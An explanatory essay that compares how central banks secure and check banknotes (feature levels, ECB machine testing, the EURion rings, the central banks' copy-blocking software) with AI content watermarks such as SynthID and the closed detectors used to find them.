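# Banknote Counterfeit Detection as a Precedent for AI Watermarks and Closed Detectors

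## Counterfeit money, AI watermarks and why they are compared

Central banks protect paper money with marks built into every note, machines that check those marks, and criminal law. Since about 2023, AI companies and lawmakers have been building a similar system for the images, video, audio and text that AI systems produce. The companies put a hidden signal in the output and run programs that look for it, and lawmakers in several places now require such signals. Two ordinary checks, one in a shop and one in a newsroom, illustrate most parts of the two systems.

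### A €20 note at the till

A shop assistant can check a €20 note in a few seconds, without equipment, using a method the European Central Bank (ECB) teaches called "feel, look and tilt". Following the ECB's leaflet for this note, the assistant feels for raised print along the left and right edges. When the assistant holds the note against the light, the paper shows its value and a portrait of Europa, a figure from Greek myth, and a small window shows the portrait again. When the assistant tilts the note, the portrait and the value appear in the hologram, and a band of light moves up and down the emerald number.

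A cashier who is still unsure can compare the note with a genuine one. Banka Slovenije, Slovenia's central bank, advises people to look for differences rather than similarities. This makes sense because counterfeiters try to make their notes look similar to real ones. Many shops also have a detection device, according to DNB, the Dutch central bank. The ECB's *Anti-counterfeiting* advises cashiers to refuse a note that fails, politely ask for another and assume that the customer is innocent. A shop that has already accepted a fake gets no compensation, and anyone who knowingly passes the note on commits a crime.

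Most checks of a banknote find nothing wrong. The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports that 444,000 counterfeits were withdrawn in 2025, a fifth fewer than the year before. That is 14 for every million genuine notes in circulation. About 27% were €20 notes. Most of the counterfeits had no security features or very poor imitations, so even a hasty check would catch them. The count excludes counterfeits that nobody has noticed yet.

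### A viral picture on the news desk

On 7 July 2026 an account on X posted a picture that seemed to show Mitch McConnell, the senior US senator from Kentucky, on life support. The picture was plausible because McConnell had gone to hospital after an emergency call on 14 June and had hardly appeared in public since. An editor who wanted to check it had no genuine picture to compare it with.

In *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, written for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Payne (2026) ran the image through a public checking tool from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The tool found SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google DeepMind developed and OpenAI also puts into its images. Payne also noted that the tubes on the senator's face blended into one another, the skin looked like plastic and the monitors in the background were warped. Searches of two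 news services found no credible outlet reporting the story.

Snopes found the same watermark, which had survived screenshots on Reddit and X. Fact-checkers had used SynthID at least once before. EBU Spotlight's *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* recounts that in January 2026 European broadcasters' fact-checkers used it on a fake picture of Nicolás Maduro's capture, hours before the White House released a real one. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* overlooks that case and treats the later one as the system's first big success.

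The public could already check files on OpenAI's page or through Google's chatbot, but each recognised only its own company's output. On 7 October 2026 Google opened the SynthID Detector, a site that covers several companies, to everyone. Until then, only selected testers could use it. Anyone can now upload an image, video or audio file after signing in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google confirmed there is no other way to get access. The site gives one of two answers. "Watermark detected" means that an AI model that uses SynthID probably made or edited the file. It does not distinguish between the two, so a wholly invented scene and a real photograph with a retouched sky can get the same result. "Watermark not detected" is much less informative. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public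 access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the file may come from a model that does not use SynthID, or heavy editing may have removed the signal.

The way an editor runs the check can also affect the result. Google lets people check files by asking its chatbot, Gemini. When The Intercept (2026) did so with a White House image in January, Gemini first reported a SynthID mark and later called the same image an authentic photograph. *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* (Schenk, 2026) describes a later case in which Gemini appeared to keep returning the result for the first file uploaded in a chat. That points to a fault in how the chatbot handles results rather than in the watermark, but an editor on a deadline would still have been misled.

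### Marks, keys and errors

A *mark* is any signal that someone adds to a banknote or a piece of content so that people or machines can learn its origin. Raised print and SynthID are both marks. A *detector* is a device or program, such as a box beside the till or a website, that reports whether a mark is present.

A detector usually needs a *key* to find a hidden digital mark. The key is a secret value that determines where the signal lies. In an example much simpler than real watermarks, each pixel in an image has a brightness between 0 and 255, and the key selects two groups of 5,000 pixels, seemingly at random. The image generator raises the brightness of the first group by 2 and lowers that of the second by 2, changes too small to see. A detector with the key subtracts the second group's average brightness from the first's. The difference is near 4 in a marked image and near 0 in an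 unmarked one. A program without the key does not have the locations of the pixels to compare.

Neither result is exact, because pixels vary anyway. If their brightness has a standard deviation of 50, chance moves the difference between the two averages by about 1 in either direction, and occasionally by more. So someone has to choose a threshold. If the detector reports an image as marked whenever the difference exceeds 3, it will wrongly report about one unmarked image in 740 as marked. Each of these errors is a *false positive*, and the share of unmarked items that produce one is the detector's false positive rate. A threshold of 4 cuts the rate to about one in 32,000, but the detector then misses half of the marked images.

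Google's researchers have published detection figures for one real system, a variant of SynthID for outside partners. Rijo reports that this variant detected 99.72% of marked images even after the worst of the alterations they tried, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Google ran that test itself and has not published such rates for the public site.

Whether a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is negligible depends on how many of the checked files are marked. Suppose a news agency uses a detector with this rate to check 10,000 pictures, ten of which carry the watermark. The detector flags practically all ten, but also about ten of the other 9,990, so about half of its alarms are wrong. If 1,000 of the pictures carry the watermark, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is wrong.

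People can also try to fool the detector. *Removal* means altering marked content so that the detector no longer finds the mark, and it can happen by accident. Meta has its own watermark, but Reuters found in July 2026 that the company's checking tool missed some of its own AI images after they were cropped. EBU Spotlight's newsroom guide describes a case where SynthID failed on a photograph of a screen, and mentions online tools whose makers claim they can remove the SynthID mark.

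*Forgery of a mark* means putting a mark on content that should not carry it. A politician caught on camera might want an AI watermark on the photograph, because an editor who ran the usual check would then drop a true story.

### Other ways to tell

A watermark is part of the content itself, while *signed metadata* is a record of origin attached to the file, with a cryptographic signature that exposes later tampering. The common standard is C2PA, and its records are called Content Credentials. They can identify real photographs as well as artificial ones. Google's Pixel 10 phones, for example, attach them to every picture from the built-in camera app, according to 9to5Google. Their weakness is that a screenshot does not include the record. OpenAI uses both watermarks and signed metadata for its images.

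*Forensic detection* doesn't rely on marks. A human or machine examiner judges whether AI made the content by looking for traces in it, as Payne did with the tangled tubes. Google sells businesses a service that looks for pixel artefacts, noise patterns and oddities in an image's frequency spectrum (InfoQ, 2026). Nvidia has one for video that should in principle work on any generator's output. EBU Spotlight tried the demo version and had mixed results.

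An AI generator's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numerical parameters its developer adjusts during training. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer may supply a marking step with it, but users can try to remove that step. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

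### Two things called a watermark

The word "watermark" causes some confusion. Arnaudo's *To Prompt a Butterfly*, in The Regulatory Review, recounts that papermakers in Fabriano, Italy, developed the paper watermark in the 13th century and that it was later used in paper money, first in England. The watermark is a picture formed by thicker and thinner areas of the sheet. Anyone can see it against the light, and central banks want everyone to know about it. The Bundesbank's *Quick test* describes a second test, in which the watermark's light areas turn darker on a dark surface.

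An AI watermark is an imperceptible mark embedded in text, images, audio or video. In an image, it consists of tiny changes to the pixels that only software can detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) also counts visible patterns as watermarks, but nearly all the systems in dispute use hidden ones.

The two kinds of watermark also differ in whether they survive copying. A photocopier can reproduce a banknote's ink but not the varying thickness of its paper, so the missing watermark exposes the copy. A copied image file keeps its AI watermark, which would otherwise be useless after the first repost.

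### What holds up the banknote arrangement

In a May 2023 essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared AI systems that pass for human to counterfeit money, calling them "counterfeit people". In the passage that Wadler (2023) quotes, Dennett observes that counterfeit money is now "merely in the nuisance category for most of us", and proposes that AI output carry a watermark modelled on the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on many banknotes that photocopiers can recognise. Dennett also wanted a law, and three years later Marcus, in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, took up the call for a ban on both making and "passing along" counterfeit people, the two acts that counterfeiting law punishes.

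Dennett judged the success against counterfeit money "limited but impressive". It rests on more than a clever pattern of rings. There are three supports.

Banknote security features and AI watermarks are compared partly because both rely on secrecy. Central banks give notes public features for people, machine-readable features for commercial equipment, and features that only the issuer can check, and they say little about the last group. A counterfeiter who does not know that a feature exists cannot set out to copy it. Similarly, the company behind an AI watermark keeps the key secret, and often the whole detection method.

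Central banks also influence detection equipment. In the euro area, they test the machines that professional cash handlers use. Internationally, the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), made up of 36 central banks and note-printing authorities, has a Counterfeit Deterrence System. This is detection software for makers of imaging products, and it stops their products from processing pictures of banknotes. According to the ECB, the makers adopted it voluntarily. With AI watermarks, the company behind the watermark usually runs the detector on its own servers and decides who may use it and how often.

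A *closed detector* is one with restrictions on its method, key or use. A company can lift one of these restrictions and keep the others. Google's public site is open to far more people than before, but Google still restricts its use by setting daily limits and forbidding bulk checks by software.

Criminal law also supports counterfeit detection by punishing people who make counterfeit money or knowingly pass it on. Lawmakers have begun to require marks on AI content and to set penalties for companies that leave them out.

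### The question, and where things stand in December 2026

Secrecy, control over detectors and criminal penalties developed around banknotes, which only the central bank may lawfully issue. Counterfeiters need equipment that someone else manufactures, so when cheap scanners and colour printers let people copy notes at home, central banks turned to the manufacturers. An open-weight image generator is harder to control this way, because users who have downloaded the file can run it without going through a manufacturer. It is unclear whether the same measures can work when anyone can run the software that makes the content.

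Several jurisdictions now legally require AI-generated content to be marked. China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. The European Union's requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, and a grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. US federal policy moved the other way when President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order, which had encouraged agencies to develop watermark standards. Trump's replacement order does not mention watermarks.

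Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao now share a watermark that anyone can check for with the public SynthID Detector, and Google has promised support for Apple soon. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos, and people were making over a million checks a day through its search engine, chatbot and browser. OpenAI began to watermark ChatGPT's text in the same week. Meta and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have their own watermarks and detectors, so an editor with a doubtful picture may have to try several sites. None of these detectors will find a watermark in a picture from a generator that doesn't apply one.

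## How banknotes are checked and who is told how

A euro note spent in a shop usually goes to a commercial bank and eventually returns to a central bank. The people and machines that handle it along the way check different features. Keesing Technologies' *The Upid model* sets out the usual classification of these features into three levels: public, machine-readable and central-bank.

*Banknote design for retailers and public* (De Heij, 2010), a study for the Dutch central bank (DNB), reproduces the number of features the ECB wanted at each level in its second series of notes.

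| Level | Who reads the features | Number planned | What officials publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, by hand and eye | 6 | What each feature looks like and how to check it |
| Machine-readable | Shop staff with a lamp or viewer, and commercial machines | 2 for hand tools, at least 4 for automatic machines | How a note looks under ultraviolet and infrared light |
| Central-bank | The issuer's sorting machines | 4 to 6 | That they exist, and roughly how many |

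De Heij's own scheme has further levels for forensic laboratories and for the software in copiers and scanners.

Using several features per level makes a banknote much harder to counterfeit if the features are statistically independent. If a counterfeiter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reproducing each of three such features well, the chance of getting all three right is one in a billion, which DNB considered safe in the days of the guilder. Independence is doubtful, though, because one material can help a forger copy several features. The first euro series had eleven features to check under ultraviolet light, and a forger with good ultraviolet inks already has much of what is needed to copy most of them. De Heij therefore recommends features that rely on different physical and chemical effects.

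### At the till

In a 2009 ECB survey that de Heij cites, 54% of cashiers in the euro area said they used no tools to check notes. They relied on the public features. De Heij proposes that designers make notes checkable within two seconds by a retailer, who takes about 120 notes a day, and within six seconds by a member of the public, who gets one or two. *Finding counterfeited banknotes* (van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2020) cites a DNB field study in which most cashiers decided within three seconds whether to accept a note, without using a device.

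In a Dutch survey that van der Horst and colleagues also cite, 70% of respondents said they had not deliberately checked a banknote in the previous five years. Mitchell, in *Banknote Security*, reports another finding from the Dutch central bank (DNB) that 75% of people knew banknotes have a watermark, but only 5% knew what it shows.

Retailers have a stronger reason to check, but still a fairly weak one. De Heij estimates that counterfeits cost the Netherlands about €2 million in 2009, mostly at retailers' expense, while shoplifting cost retailers about €325 million. Shop staff also dislike the arguments that can follow when they refuse a note. An automatic detector with a red light or a beep spares them some of this, because the cashier can point to the machine and ask for another note.

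Shops that want to check more than the public features can use hand tools, and central banks publish what these should show. According to the Bundesbank, the horizontal serial number and glossy stripe on €100 and €200 notes glow red-orange under ultraviolet light, and a quarter circle in the centre of the back glows green. Under infrared light, the value numeral and the horizontal serial number are visible. Bank of Finland's *Recognition of banknotes* lists similar checks for people who handle cash professionally, then adds simply that some devices can detect machine-readable features.

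The ultraviolet lamp, for years the most common device in Dutch shops, shows how a feature for professionals can become less reliable. DNB encouraged shops to use lamps from the mid-1980s. Ultraviolet inks for ink-jet printers later became easy to buy, and by 2006, de Heij reports, about 80% of euro counterfeits had some imitation of the glow. Many glowed more brightly than real notes, and staff could take the brightness as a sign that a note was real. Washed genuine notes could also light up, because some detergents contain bleaching agents. In DNB's tests, shop staff mistook fakes for real notes and real notes for fakes. Since 2006, DNB has advised shops not to rely on the lamp.

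### What people can see and feel

Van der Horst and colleagues tested how well people can spot counterfeits when they are trying to. They mixed 20 counterfeit €20 and €50 notes, each of which had already fooled at least one person, with 40 genuine ones. In one experiment, 63 members of the public and 14 central-bank experts judged pictures of the notes on a screen, shown for half a second, one second or up to ten seconds. In another, 30 members of the public and ten experts handled the notes for about a second or for up to ten. Some wore a sleep mask and judged by touch alone.

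The researchers scored people with a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"), which combines the share of fakes they caught with the share of genuine notes they wrongly rejected:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of fakes caught, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine notes rejected. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who guesses scores 0. The researchers treat 1.25 as reasonably good, and the highest possible score in their study was 3.92.

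Members of the public who saw a picture for half a second scored about 0.86 on average, and looking for longer made no clear difference. Those who only touched a note, for about a second, did worse, averaging 0.58. People who could both see and feel the note did far better, averaging about 1.8 in little more than a second and about 2.4 when allowed up to ten seconds, though they typically used fewer than five. A person with a score of 1.8 who made both kinds of mistake equally often would catch about 82% of the fakes and reject about 18% of the genuine notes.

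De Nederlandsche Bank's *A Counterfeit banknote can be recognised in a second* (2020) presents these results to the public, but its title overstates how easily people spot counterfeits if it is meant to describe a shop. A third of the test notes were fake, and the participants knew that a considerable number were. A cashier who took 120 notes a day and rejected 18% of the genuine ones would turn away more than 20 good notes daily, which no shop would tolerate. Cashiers therefore have to lean heavily towards accepting notes, and the rarity of counterfeits pushes them further that way. At the 2025 rate of 14 counterfeits per million genuine notes, a cashier might see one, very roughly, every 600 working days. Van der Horst and colleagues cite a visual-search experiment by other researchers, in which people were more than four times as likely to miss a target when targets appeared in 1% of trials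 as when they appeared in half.

The central-bank experts scored much higher than the public when given the same amount of time. Training probably accounts for part of the gap, but few shops will train a cashier to spot counterfeits that turn up every couple of years.

### At the bank

After closing, the shopkeeper feeds the day's takings into a deposit machine at the bank. Timmermans, who worked on counterfeit prevention at the National Bank of Belgium, lists ultraviolet, infrared and magnetic signals among the features such machines can read. The manufacturer decides which ones each model uses. De Heij explains that the ECB similarly left the development of shop detectors to the market.

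The European Central Bank (2010) laid down what the machine must do with each note in Decision ECB/2010/14, which it has amended several times since. There are four main outcomes:

- The machine returns anything it does not recognise as a euro note, such as a foreign note or one with a large piece missing.
- It keeps a suspected counterfeit, meaning a note with the right image and format but with at least one security feature absent or clearly out of tolerance. The bank does not credit the customer's account, and it passes the note to the national authorities with the account holder's details.
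- It also keeps a note that it can't clearly authenticate, usually because the note is worn or dirty. The bank may credit the account in this case, and the note goes to the national central bank.
- It accepts a genuine note and the bank credits the account. If the note is in good condition, the bank can issue it again. If not, the bank returns it to the central bank.

The bank has at most 20 working days to hand over suspect and unclear notes. A customer who cancels the deposit doesn't get these notes back.

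The European Central Bank (2025) acknowledged that in some countries a high percentage of the notes machines flag as suspected counterfeits turn out to be genuine, so honest customers wait for their money while the authorities examine good notes. An amendment in force since November 2025 lets national central banks authorise a second run on another tested machine. If that machine also suspects the note, the bank sends it to the authorities. If it accepts the note, the bank still may not reissue it and must hand it to the national central bank. The European Central Bank (2019) had already introduced a second run for the unclear notes because genuine ones kept getting mixed up with them.

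Trained staff can check notes by hand instead, but the bank may then pay those notes out only over the counter. A note that goes into a cash machine must normally have passed a check by a tested machine or come straight from a central bank.

### At the central bank

Worn notes eventually go back to the central bank, which sorts them on its own machines. According to Timmermans, these machines read several features, some of which are known only to central banks. In AI watermarking terms, this detector is closed in both method and use, because outsiders don't know everything it measures and can't run a note through it. A shop detector is closed only in its method, since anyone can buy one and use it.

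Officials disclose very little about the security features meant for central banks. De Heij gives a rough split for those the ECB planned, with two or three in the paper and two or three added by the printing works. The same study sketches three model banknotes and names the inks, foils and tactile patterns meant for the public, but it leaves the central-bank entries blank for security reasons.

The US Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints dollar notes, has asked industry for new machine-readable features, according to Route Fifty's *BEP seeks machine-readable counterfeit detection* (2021). The Bureau wanted features that even specialists would find hard to identify or explain, and that only a sensitive, stand-alone detector could read.

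Central-bank features are most useful when a counterfeit gets past commercial machines, because the central bank's sorter should still reject it. Timmermans suggests watching for a rise in the share of counterfeits that central banks find themselves, as this would be an early sign that commercial machines are missing counterfeits.

This check comes late, however, and covers only notes that return to the central bank. By December 2013, when Timmermans gave the talk behind the article, private cash handlers already detected more than 95% of forged euro notes. Central banks were also closing branches and handling less of the cash themselves. They can use a secret feature to learn that counterfeits are getting through, but the shopkeeper who accepted one still bears the loss.

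### How a machine gets on the ECB's list

Commercial machines do most of the detecting, so their quality matters. The Eurosystem (the ECB and the national central banks of the euro countries) tests them and publishes the names of those that pass.

Before a new series of banknotes comes out, the Eurosystem gives machine manufacturers information on the notes' machine-readable features so that they can build machines that recognise the notes. To have a machine tested, a manufacturer applies to a national central bank. The European Central Bank's *Successfully tested types of banknote handling machine* sets out what the manufacturer must provide, including a statement of which security features the machine checks and how, so the central bank learns the method of a detector that stays closed to everyone else.

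The central bank then feeds the machine a test deck, as the European Central Bank's *Procedures for testing banknote handling machine types* explains. The deck contains genuine notes, counterfeits typical of those in circulation, and reproductions that the Eurosystem has made to imitate certain properties of a euro note. A machine that relied on only one of those properties could accept such a reproduction as genuine. National central banks can add local counterfeits to cover the latest developments in their countries. The test covers every denomination, series and feeding direction that the machine supports.

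To pass the test, a machine must not accept any counterfeit or imitation as genuine, and it must classify at least 90% of the euro notes as fit for use. Customer-operated machines must sort at least 99% of the notes as genuine. Those that link deposits to an account must also sort at least 90% of the counterfeits into one of the two categories of notes that the machine keeps rather than returns to the customer. A separate test checks that the machine reliably links each suspect note to the right account holder.

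When a machine passes, the ECB adds it to a published list within a month. The result is valid throughout the euro area for about a year, and the manufacturer has to submit the machine for another test to keep it on the list. An update that affects the machine's core functions also requires a new test. Some models are listed without being tested because the manufacturer guarantees in writing that their hardware and software are the same as those of a model that passed.

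The legal duty falls on the banks and other professional cash handlers that use the machines. They may start using a machine for these checks only if its type is on the list. They must keep the factory settings that passed, unless they agree stricter ones with the national central bank. Subject to national law, the central bank can inspect their premises without warning and take samples of the notes they have sorted. If it finds a breach, it can stop them from reissuing the denomination concerned until they correct the breach.

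A pass means that the machine caught every counterfeit in the deck on the day of the test, and the ECB claims nothing more. The Eurosystem updates the deck about every two months with counterfeits recently found in circulation. But a forger may start printing the day after a test, and the new fake may imitate an infrared pattern that no counterfeit in the deck had. A perfect score against the old deck doesn't show whether the machine will detect the new fake. The ECB therefore gives no warranty, and it urges manufacturers and users to keep their machines up to date. If a listed machine cannot detect a counterfeit that the Eurosystem knows about, the ECB must take that type of machine off the list, even before its year on the list is over.

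Timmermans would like the test decks to contain counterfeits that are harder to detect. Manufacturers have an incentive to build what the test requires, so harder decks would push them to make detectors that check more features. He also wants the tests to cover every software version still in use, because a bank that hasn't installed an update is running a different detector from the one that passed most recently.

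The European Central Bank's *Testing of banknote authentication devices* describes voluntary testing, free to manufacturers, for the smaller detectors used in shops. These devices must also catch every counterfeit in the deck. They are tested on 20 genuine notes of each denomination and series they support, and must accept at least 90%. A listed device could therefore reject one genuine note in ten, but the ECB publishes each device's percentage so that shops can compare them. Ultraviolet lamps and magnifying glasses aren't eligible because the user has to decide whether a note is genuine.

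### Approval of manufacturers in the United States

The Bureau of Engraving and Printing estimates that more than ten million machines in commercial use accept or reject dollar notes, and it is in contact with more than 70 companies that make these machines. Under a procedure dated June 2026, the Bureau approves a manufacturer after a security background check on the firm and its key employees. Makers of cash counters, vending equipment, gaming machines and self-service kiosks can apply, but resellers, distributors and maintenance centres cannot.

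Approved companies may test newly designed notes on their equipment before the public sees them. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Banknote Equipment Manufacturers* describes a programme in which company staff run these tests at approved locations, using samples with no monetary value. In 2012 the Bureau was supplying such samples at least six to eight months before a note's release. Approved companies can also get access to real counterfeits, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond keeps for this purpose. Under an earlier version of the Bureau's procedure, the Richmond bank would normally require a separate nondisclosure agreement first.

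In practice, a manufacturer in the United States needs something close to a licence to get early access to new notes and a supply of counterfeits. This approval does not certify that its machines work. In the euro system, central banks test machines and list those that pass, and professional cash handlers must choose one of these. The 2010 decision promises manufacturers information about machine-readable features and does not mention background checks, but the Eurosystem decides what that information includes. Neither the American approval nor the European list restricts who may buy a finished detector.

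### What counterfeiters can learn from machines

Timmermans describes how a counterfeiter could use a deposit machine to test forged notes. The counterfeiter opens a bank account with a false identity and deposits a note to see whether the machine accepts it. If the counterfeiter has printed three batches that differ only in their infrared ink, three deposits may be enough to identify the best one, even if the counterfeiter doesn't know how the machine works.

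The euro rules make it risky for a forger to test notes by depositing them. The machine keeps any note it suspects, and the authorities receive it with the account details. Even a credited deposit doesn't show that the note passed, because the bank may credit a worn or unclear note and still send it for examination. A forger who buys a detector can test notes at home as often as they like, without leaving a record with a bank. Someone who probes a public AI watermark detector is in a similar position, because they can upload another version after a failed attempt.

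Machine-readable features are also hard to keep secret because so many people have to know about them. Timmermans explains that central banks have had to release far more technical detail than they used to so that commercial machines work reliably. A forger would want to know both what the features are and how particular machines detect them, and a manufacturer could leak either. Some of the information is already public because, as De Heij points out, patent applications by central banks or their suppliers can reveal the basic principle of a feature.

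At the time, Timmermans knew of no euro counterfeit designed to get past commercial machines, but could not rule one out. If one appeared, the affected machines would have to stop sorting notes for reissue until the manufacturer had fixed them. Other companies and the central bank would have to take over the work, and they might not have the capacity. The fix could take a while. When the new €5 note appeared in May 2013, it took several months to adapt all the machines already in use.

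De Heij also worries that if a central bank endorses a detector, shops may rely entirely on the machine instead of looking at the notes, and a counterfeit that the machine misses could then spread unchecked. This may be one reason the ECB says its list is not a recommendation and that shop detectors can't entirely replace the user's own judgement.

### New notes and new secrets

Central-bank features let the issuer detect counterfeits that have passed everyone else's machines. To restore protection at the lower levels, the issuer has to replace features that have leaked or that forgers have learned to imitate. De Heij describes how features move down the levels over time. The ultraviolet glow began in the 1970s as a machine-readable feature for central banks, reached shops around 1985, and was a poor guide to authenticity by 2006. ISARD, another machine feature from the 1970s, became a feature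 of the euro that people can feel by scratching the note with a fingernail.

De Heij suggests that a central bank tell the public about some of a banknote's security features and keep others in reserve, printed on the note but unannounced. When counterfeiters have learned to copy the publicised features, the bank can announce the others without issuing a new note.

More often it has to change the note itself. When the first forged guilder notes turned up in 1836, DNB immediately ordered a new series with a different watermark. De Nieuwe Schatkamer's *What goes into designing a new banknote* recounts how the plain brown colour of the Dutch 100-guilder note made it vulnerable to copying in the late 1970s. As fakes spread and public trust fell, DNB urgently commissioned a safer design from Ootje Oxenaar.

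Replacement used to be much rarer. The German mark notes first issued in 1948 circulated until the mid-1990s, and the US dollar had no major redesign between 1928 and 1996. By 2010 the US authorities were aiming for a new design every seven to ten years. The ECB had also assumed a life of about seven years, but its project overran. Work on the second euro series started in 2003, and the new €5 note came out ten years later.

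A new series doesn't protect anyone immediately. The old notes remain in use alongside it. De Heij stresses that shops don't want to buy a new detector for each series, so a new series has to keep some features that existing machines can read, and forgers can go on studying those. A new machine-readable feature is of little use until machines have sensors for it, and Timmermans warns that an old sensor may read a sophisticated new feature badly. He wants designers and machine makers to work together before the central bank chooses its features, which would mean telling manufacturers even earlier.

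Introducing a new note can temporarily increase counterfeiting. Counterfeiting rose after Canada introduced a new $10 note in 1999, and again after Britain introduced a new £20 note in 2007. According to de Heij, the Canadian note had too few security features, and the central bank had to reissue it with a holographic stripe. But counterfeiting also rose after the Dutch 25-guilder note was introduced in 1989, so weak design may not be the whole explanation. People who have never seen a new note also have little to compare a fake with.

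The ECB is preparing the next euro series. It unveiled shortlisted designs in July 2026 and, according to The Irish Times' *Beethoven or birds?* (2026), invited the public to vote on them, but had not yet announced when the notes would come into use.

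## How copiers, software and printers act against counterfeiting

A deposit machine can catch a counterfeit only after someone has made it. Central banks have also tried to prevent copying by getting manufacturers to build controls into their products. Colour copiers and some imaging programs check for a mark on the banknote and stop if they detect it. Many colour laser printers instead add their own mark to every page, which can help investigators trace a forged note to the machine that printed it.

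Banknote designers had an older defence that needed no help from manufacturers. They drew fine patterns that produce visible interference when copied at low resolution. Murdoch (2006) points out in *Software detection of banknote images* that this doesn't work against modern high-resolution equipment.

### Five rings and a photocopier

The EURion constellation is a pattern of five small rings, each about 1 mm across. Its name combines Orion, the constellation it resembles, with EUR, the currency code for the euro. Many banknotes have carried the pattern since 1997, according to *Recognizing Banknote Patterns for Protecting Economic Transactions*, a poster from the University of Deusto. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn spotted it when a colour photocopier would not copy banknotes. Dennett later proposed the pattern as a model for AI watermarks.

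The rings are easy to overlook because designers work them into the picture. They appear as musical notes on the £20 note, stars on euro notes and the zeros of small background 20s on the $20 note, according to an article in The Observer that the journalist McCullagh (2004) forwarded to a mailing list in *Eurocrats order software to include do-not-copy-currency feature*.

*The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002), a one-page sheet, explains how a machine can find the rings. They are usually yellow, sometimes green or orange, and stand out in the blue channel, the part of a scan that records blue light. Yellow ink absorbs blue light, so rings that look pale to a person look dark there. The machine can then apply a matched filter, which slides a small template of a ring across the image, multiplies each template value by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. The total peaks where the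 template lies over a ring of the right size, about 12 pixels across in a scan at 300 dots per inch.

The last step is to check whether five of these peaks form the constellation. Five points have ten distances between them, which stay the same however the user turns the note on the glass. An ordinary document may contain many small circles, but five of them are unlikely to match all ten distances by chance.

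*Software Detection of Currency* (Murdoch, 2004) reports that the EURion pattern of rings was both necessary and sufficient to stop the photocopier tested from copying a sheet. EURion therefore has no key to protect it. Anyone who knows how the rings are arranged can forge the mark, usually harmlessly, by printing it on their own document to stop such a copier from duplicating it.

### Software from the central banks

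By 2000 counterfeiters could use a scanner, a home computer and a printer instead of a photocopier. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004), in May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks authorised work on a system to deter this kind of counterfeiting. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) then developed the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS). By March 2004 several leading hardware and software makers had adopted it voluntarily.

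The central banks gave the software to the imaging industry free of charge. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* reports that Adobe first included it in Photoshop CS, released in October 2003, and that the central banks had asked Adobe not to publicise this. When the press found out a few months later, Adobe said that other companies had adopted the software earlier. The US Federal Reserve would not disclose how many had, citing confidentiality agreements.

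Murdoch's slides for a workshop in May 2004 list Photoshop, Jasc's Paint Shop Pro, printer drivers from HP and scanner software from Canon among the products with the system. The programmers of these products did not know how it recognised a banknote. Adobe and Jasc said that including it was optional, and that they had no access to its source code or the details of its algorithm. They received a sealed module that their programs could call whenever a user opened an image.

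The companies still had some influence over it. Adobe said publicly that the central banks' earlier versions had not been accepted because their false positive rate was too high. If the module wrongly flagged one ordinary picture in 100,000 and customers opened ten million pictures a day, they would see 100 mistaken messages about counterfeiting every day. They would complain to Adobe rather than to a central bank.

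Even a correct detection could annoy an honest user. Homren, who edits a newsletter for collectors of books about coins and money, quotes a complaint that Photoshop CS blocked uses that US law permits. The law allows one-sided colour pictures of dollar notes if they are less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the real size. The module could detect the note, but not whether the user planned to print a legal copy. The G10 governors responded that central banks would supply images for lawful use on terms set by the banks, in a statement that the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group also publishes.

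Murdoch found the letters DMRC in the module's code. This is the stock-market symbol of Digimarc, an American company that specialises in digital watermarks. Later news reports confirmed that Digimarc had written the software for the CBCDG. The central banks did not disclose what the module detects, but given the supplier, it is most likely a digital watermark, in this case a faint signal in the printed design, much like an AI watermark.

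The arrangement has lasted. Digimarc (2022) announced that its agreement with the central banks had been renewed two years early and now runs to 31 December 2029. The CBCDG has grown from 27 members in 2004 to 36. Its members include most of the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Turkey and South Africa, but not China or India.

### Learning from a detector without reading it

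The CDS is a closed detector whose method is secret, but anyone with Photoshop could run it as often as they liked. Murdoch, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote software to generate test images and run them through the CDS automatically.

Murdoch's images contradicted the common assumption, still repeated by The Observer in June 2004, that the programs looked for EURion. A piece of the £10 note containing every known instance of the rings did not trigger the detector. Adding one column of pixels at the right-hand edge did trigger it, and the detector still recognised the larger piece as currency after Murdoch blanked out the rings.

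Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro also blocked an image from the $20 note that contained no EURion rings, but they opened it once Murdoch cropped off its black border. Cropping changes an image's histogram, the count of how many pixels have each colour, and some people believed that certain printers recognised money from its histogram. Murdoch therefore tried a tiled version with the same histogram as the blocked image. Both programs opened it, so the histogram alone could not be the trigger.

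Both programs also gave the same results on borderline images like these. Detectors that two companies had written independently would be unlikely to fail on exactly the same images, and Murdoch concluded that the programs shared their detection code.

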